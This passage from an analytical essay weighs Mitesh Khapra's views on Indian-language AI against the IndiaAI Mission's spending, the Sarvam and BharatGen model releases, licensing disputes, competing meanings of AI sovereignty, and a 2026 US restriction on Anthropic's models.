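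Khan and Khapra objected that such models wrote well but got facts wrong, and they called the transfer of knowledge from English one of the biggest open problems. A likely explanation is that a model can learn Hindi grammar from a modest amount of text, while the facts it learned in English remain tied to English wording. In November 2025, Kunchukuttan still listed "inability to transfer from English" as a cause of poor performance.

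One weakness of the objection is that it also applies to training from scratch. Khan and Khapra accept that a new Indian model would still have to learn much of what it knows from English, and it would then have to use that knowledge in Tamil. It might do this better if it were trained on both languages from the start, but they offer no experiment that compares the two methods.

The starting models have also improved. Llama 2 learned almost entirely from English, while newer open models such as Google's Gemma 4 learned from many languages, so developers no longer have to teach them Hindi from almost nothing. Claude's scores show that knowledge can transfer very well in a large enough multilingual model, though Claude is closed, so Indian developers cannot adapt it themselves.

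Adapting an existing model can reduce the number of tokens it needs for Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes an extension of the starting model's tokenizer that cut the average across eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. Gujarati improved most, from 3.61 to 1.91. The developers also tested a larger extension that reduced token counts further, but rejected it because it needed a second set of embeddings and made one language worse.

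Translation offers the most useful comparison of quality. AI4Bharat trained IndicTrans2, its 2023 translator, from scratch. Indic Translate, its 2026 successor from Bodhan AI, is Gemma 4 trained further on about 28.7 billion tokens. By Bodhan AI's own figures, IndicTrans2 still does better on single sentences despite being much smaller, in 21 of 22 languages when translating into English and in 14 when translating from it. Indic Translate does better on whole documents. Analytics Vidhya reports that it scores 58.97 there, against 31.93 for IndicTrans2, on a scale that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

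The sentence test may favour IndicTrans2, since AI4Bharat developed the test and the model together, and a translator is a much narrower tool than a general language model. But the pattern makes sense, because careful training on Indian data was enough to produce a very good sentence translator, while the ability to follow a long document is expensive to build from scratch and easy to get by starting from a Google model.

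Foreign labs could also do the work by adding open Indian datasets to their models' pre-training, which Khapra welcomes. Anthropic has done something similar with data it curated itself in ten of India's most widely spoken languages, and says its models improved as a result. Relying on foreign labs is probably the quickest way to reach most Indians. But Anthropic's ten languages don't include Odia, Kashmiri or Dogri, the three that Khan and Khapra named as neglected. A foreign company has little commercial reason to add Dogri, and if it does, it may not publish the model's weights.

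On quality alone, the evidence favours collecting Indian data and using it to adapt strong open models. Training from scratch may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as independence from foreign suppliers, but the four defects Khan and Khapra describe do not show that it is necessary.

### "Native Indic models" and Nvidia

A year after the article, Khapra seemed to ask for something closer to training from scratch. In the "afterthought" remark that Inc42 reported, he said the ten trillion tokens were needed to "build native Indic models". He did not define "native", which could mean a model that Indian developers train from scratch, or one whose tokenizer and data represent Indian languages well. He was explaining why the lab wanted more data, and said the collection would include cultural as well as linguistic information. The second meaning therefore fits better, even though he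 used "Indic", the word he and Khan had rejected as too narrow.

His organisations have built on foreign models. AI4Bharat's *IndicSeamless* (2025) is a version of Meta's speech translation model further trained on the lab's data. Analytics Vidhya traced all four systems in Bodhan AI's 2026 release to models from Nvidia, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

Sources name different Nvidia models as the base of the speech recogniser. Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026) reports that Khapra introduced it in August, shortly before the full release. Press coverage of the September launch, including Vishnukumar's article and the agency report in Free Press Journal, says Bodhan AI post-trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 speech model, meaning it trained the finished model further for a new purpose. But Bodhan AI's technical page gives Canary-1b-v2 as the base of the downloadable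 recogniser. Both accounts could be true, because the page for Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-flex*, a sister model, mentions a separate version for live transcription, which may be the one built on Nemotron.

Bodhan AI based its speech recogniser on Canary, which Nvidia made for 25 European languages. The team kept the design of Canary's encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and trained a new decoder, which turns those numbers into text and holds about a third of the system's 1.2 billion parameters. According to Analytics Vidhya, the team used 1.3 million hours of audio, some of it synthetic. On the Voice of India benchmark, the new system made about half as many errors as AI4Bharat's previous recogniser, which had an error rate of 17.8%. Much of that improvement may have come from the extra audio rather than from Nvidia's model. Still, a system with European origins now beats Google's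 Gemini 3 Pro in every language on the benchmark, which is evidence against the idea that only a model with Indian origins can serve Indian languages well.

One drawback of this approach is that anyone who uses the recogniser must comply with Nvidia's licence as well as Bodhan AI's. Khapra does not appear to mind. Free Press Journal paraphrases him as saying that the partnership helps bring open, state-of-the-art tools to developers sooner. At the same launch, his colleague Ravindran said that AI for India "requires going beyond adapting existing models", although the four models he was discussing were themselves adapted. Khapra has not been quoted as taking Ravindran's position.

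Speech recognition also needs much less general knowledge than a chatbot does, so success with Canary doesn't prove that an adapted language model would answer correctly about what people in Chennai eat for breakfast. None of the four systems is the general-purpose Indian LLM that Khan and Khapra described in 2024. Vishnukumar reports that Nvidia and Bodhan AI are working together on data, training methods and tests for future Indian-language foundation models, so Khapra's next attempt at one may well start from Nvidia's work too.

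## Where his views stand in the debate over the IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government pays for models as well as data. Much of the money for models comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. Its budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about $1.25 billion, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) divides as follows:

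| Part of the mission | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre, which funds Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Courses, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 9% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

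The money for computing subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models. In a white paper for the government's principal scientific adviser, Jain and Thakur count more than 38,000 GPUs by December 2025. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies can rent them for Rs 65 an hour.

Data gets very little by comparison. The hand-made dataset that Khapra priced at Rs 99 crore would use up half of the datasets budget. The comparison is slightly unfair because Bhashini pays for language data separately, and the mission's platform, AIKosh, mainly gathers existing datasets. It held 10,021 of them in February 2026, though that count doesn't measure their size or quality.

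Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, argued that the mission had concentrated on hardware and, to some extent, language models, while neglecting data, talent and research. Even Sarvam, a well-funded start-up, had resorted to synthetic data. Suri's criticism is close to Khapra's priorities, but Suri also wants Indian data to set Indian models apart from foreign ones, and data that anyone can download does less to achieve that.

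S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, says in Outlook Business' *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan* that the mission deliberately started its model programme later than the rest, after a debate about whether India should build a model or rely on open ones and focus on applications. The call went out in January 2025 and drew 506 proposals by the end of April. The government had picked 20 by July 2026, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

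### What Sarvam and BharatGen released

Sarvam AI, whose chief executive Pratyush Kumar helped start AI4Bharat, won the first award on 26 April 2025. When it announced the award, the company promised a large model for reasoning, a small one for live conversation and a compact one for phones and other devices. Kumar said the company was "collaborating with AI4Bharat at IIT Madras" to build them.

Accounts differ on how much Sarvam received. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reports a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore for six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia GPUs. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts the financial and computing support at Rs 246.72 crore. The smaller figure is almost exactly 40% of the larger, and the mission pays at most 40% of GPU costs, according to Free Press Journal's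 *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. So Rs 246.72 crore is probably the full price of the computing, and Rs 98.68 crore the part the government covered.

BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by IIT Bombay, got far more. Its award was Rs 989 crore, according to Business Today, or about half the Innovation Centre's budget.

Both groups launched models at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam AI's models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The company says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained them from scratch in India, on 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively. Both totals exceed the ten trillion tokens that Khapra named as a goal in 2025, but Sarvam reached them by including code, mathematics, general web pages and synthetic text.

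Sarvam's models have had mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger model 18 points on a general intelligence index, compared with 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 23 for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air, two open-weight models of similar size. The larger Sarvam model also tended to guess rather than decline to answer. In Sarvam's own test in Indian languages, however, it won about 90% of comparisons with other models.

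However, Sarvam made that test by translating 110 English prompts into the 22 scheduled languages. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers, partly against reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to compare fluency and usefulness, but it probably measures little of the cultural knowledge that Khan and Khapra wanted.

BharatGen's model is smaller, with 17 billion parameters. It covers English, Hindi and 21 other Indian languages and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026). Two more mission-funded releases followed in November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Soket's EKA-1 covers all 22 scheduled languages, and ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection.

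### Must publicly funded models be open?

In mid-2025 it looked as if Sarvam's models would be closed. Mittal and Nadh (2025), in *Navigating the Open v. Closed Source AI Debate with Kailash Nadh*, discussed a national model that was "not expected to be open-source at first". Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded start-ups could open their work while Sarvam, with a taxpayer subsidy, kept its work closed. Kumar replied that the government was getting equity in return for the computing. Sarvam then promised permissive licences, and the mission's chief executive said that all mission-sponsored models would be publicly available.

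Kumar had a point about the money. Free Press Journal relays a report that the government would hold 1–2% of Sarvam in a funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of about $12 million. But a shareholding gives the state only a financial return. It doesn't let a university study the model or a rival start-up build on it, and Khapra's case for openness depends on those benefits.

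Sarvam released the weights of both models, as it had promised. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. BharatGen, despite its much larger public award, released Param2 under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to sell a product based on it. Digital Terminal's *BharatGen Launches 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* nevertheless describes the release as open and says companies can start building with it immediately.

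Neither licence determines what happens to the training data. Sarvam says it curated its datasets in-house and describes them only by broad category, so although other developers can adapt its models, they could not repeat the training. AI4Bharat publishes its data and collection tools, which makes its work more open in this respect than the mission's best-known model.

### Four kinds of control

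"Sovereign AI" has no settled meaning in India. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) reports that a group met in Delhi in December to work out definitions that could guide procurement and investment. People in the debate use the term to mean control of data, model weights, computing, or the skill to train models. Open Indian data contributes very differently to each.

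Once AI4Bharat has openly published a set of recordings and others have copied it, no foreign government or company can take it away from Indian developers. But open data gives India no control over who uses it or profits from it. Someone who thinks sovereignty means keeping Indian data for Indian companies should oppose Khapra's approach.

Control of weights means having a copy of a finished model that nobody can switch off. Data alone doesn't provide this, because someone still has to train the model. A developer can get most of this control by downloading a foreign open-weight model. Owning a model also gives an Indian developer the right to set its licence and decide whether there will be a next version.

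Having Indian data does not give India access to computing. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, told Business Today that India will have to import chips for now and that this might change in perhaps five years. Sarvam trained its "sovereign" models on American-designed GPUs, and Raghavan said in a February keynote that it could not have trained them without the mission's grant, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

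Data indirectly helps people learn to train models. Students can learn a great deal by cleaning a speech dataset and training a small recogniser on it, but they can't learn to run thousands of GPUs for months without the GPUs. Kumar told Business Today that Sarvam measures its progress by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive language model it has in-house. The core group that built its language models has only about 15 people, which is impressive but also fragile. Suri cites a survey in which only about a fifth of leading Indian AI researchers were staying in the country in 2022.

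### Build, adapt or specialise

Raghavan makes the most forceful case for building. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 he said, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," and compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that the data he meant were the questions Indians type into foreign chatbots, which he said companies abroad use to improve their models.

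The cotton argument is about where models run, and a foreign open-weight model on a server in India also keeps users' questions in the country. Sarvam itself now sells access to foreign models alongside its own, through a service it presents as an Indian alternative for running models on GPUs in the country. Raghavan made a better argument in his February keynote, where he said that technical leads are temporary but a country has to understand a core technology "from the foundational level". His argument is about skill, which a country doesn't gain just by downloading someone else's model.

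Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, is more concerned with what goes into a model. He told Shaastra that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values that developers instil in the final stage. As an example, he said no foreign service could reliably answer a question in Marathi about a Maharashtra government resolution on water distribution. An adapted model with access to the resolution might well do so, so the example supports using Indian data more clearly than it supports training from scratch. Ramakrishnan still wants India to work with other countries, and BharatGen has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to train a shared model and then make their own versions.

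Kumar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks worrying about India's lack of a ChatGPT rival is a distraction. In The Federal's *Why India should stop worrying about building an AI foundational model*, he argues that scarce capital should go where it matters most, that poor education is the deeper problem and that Indian companies have always been better at applications. He concedes that building a model is now more an engineering problem than a scientific one, which makes it cheaper and weakens his case somewhat. Zoho has trained its own small models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

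The Wadhwani Foundation objects mainly to spending public money on building models. In *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*, it warns that new models can be out of date within months. Sarvam's scores in April support that warning. The foundation wants the government to pay for open datasets and shared computing while private companies take the risk of building models. But it also praises BharatGen's first, much smaller model as something Indian developers can build on, so it does not oppose every publicly funded model.

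Sushant Sachdeva, a researcher at OpenAI and the University of Toronto, gives similar advice. According to Storyboard18, he thinks India should make good models for its own languages by building on public models and datasets, because building foundation models would put it in direct competition with the world's richest AI companies. OpenAI would be one of those competitors, so his advice calls for some caution, but his estimate of the costs is hard to dispute.

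Manabendra Saharia, a civil engineer at IIT Delhi, favours training models from scratch where foreign ones fail and the task is small enough to be affordable. He says India faces "a false choice" between competing at the frontier and only fine-tuning other people's models. With Nvidia, he built a 300-million-parameter prototype trained on Indian satellite data, because similar global models do badly on India's varied terrain. His approach is convincing for maps and perhaps for speech, but a general language model needs far more data and computing.

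Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher, doubts that complete sovereignty is possible for any country. In Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), she says countries manage their dependencies instead, and expects them to form blocs that share resources. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, likewise wants India to manage its dependence and aim for useful AI rather than the most advanced model. This is sensible, but it leaves open which dependencies India can tolerate.

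### The June 2026 restriction

That summer, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) says the government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about forty organisations, none of them Indian.

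The episode showed Indian developers that a foreign government could remove a service they relied on without consulting them. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) says it made Raghavan's warnings more credible. The models came back in less than three weeks, but Washington could issue another order.

An Indian model trained from scratch is less clearly the answer. Anyone running a downloaded model could have kept using it, whether it came from Sarvam, Google or Alibaba. Bodhan AI's later systems, which adapt foreign open weights, have the same protection. No Indian model could have replaced what Anthropic withdrew, since Sarvam's larger model was already well behind open models of the same size. Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model for work such as coding and cybersecurity, which would narrow the gap if it succeeds.

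The builders' best reply comes from Sashikumaar Ganesan, the founder of ZenteiQ, who told Shaastra that foreign companies release open weights because it helps their own businesses and may stop once they no longer need to. Indian developers would keep their old copies, but those would soon fall behind, and the country would then need people who know how to train new models. This is a good reason for India to keep a capable training team, even if the team's models are not the best available.

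A restriction on chips would be much worse. Bhandari points out that a US rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, would have limited how many AI chips most countries could import, and that a future administration could bring it back. GPUs already in India would keep working, but the country could not easily add more. The mission has spent heavily on access to computing, but India still depends on imported chips, which is why Bhandari insists that buying computing is different from building capability.

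### Khapra's place in the debate

Khapra's emphasis on data is useful to both sides. Raghavan and Kumar need Indian text and speech to train new models, while Sachdeva and the Wadhwani Foundation want open datasets so that developers can adapt existing models. His lab's backers are divided too. Nandan Nilekani, one of its main donors, has promoted India as the world's "use-case capital" for AI, putting applications ahead of a race to build models.

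In print, Khapra leans towards India building its own models. His 2024 article with Khan called for an open-source Indian LLM, and the remark attributed to him about a "perpetually dependent position" concerns learning to build foundation models. If the quotation is accurate, he was talking about skill, which India could acquire by training mid-sized models without trying to match the strongest American ones. Sarvam's openly licensed models are the closest so far to what he and Khan called for, though the models' cultural knowledge is largely untested.

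His institutions are also involved in the mission. AI4Bharat is Sarvam's named collaborator, although Sarvam says it developed and carried out every stage of training in-house, so the lab's contribution is unclear. IIT Madras belongs to the BharatGen consortium and is working with Sarvam and the Tamil Nadu government on a research park with its own AI data centre. These ties give Khapra a professional interest in the mission's success, but they don't show what he thinks of its choices.

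He does not appear to have commented publicly on the mission's funding, Sarvam's 2026 releases or the June restriction. It is therefore unknown whether he would move money from GPUs to data, whether he thinks BharatGen's licence is too strict, or whether the loss of Anthropic's models changed his mind about building on foreign ones.
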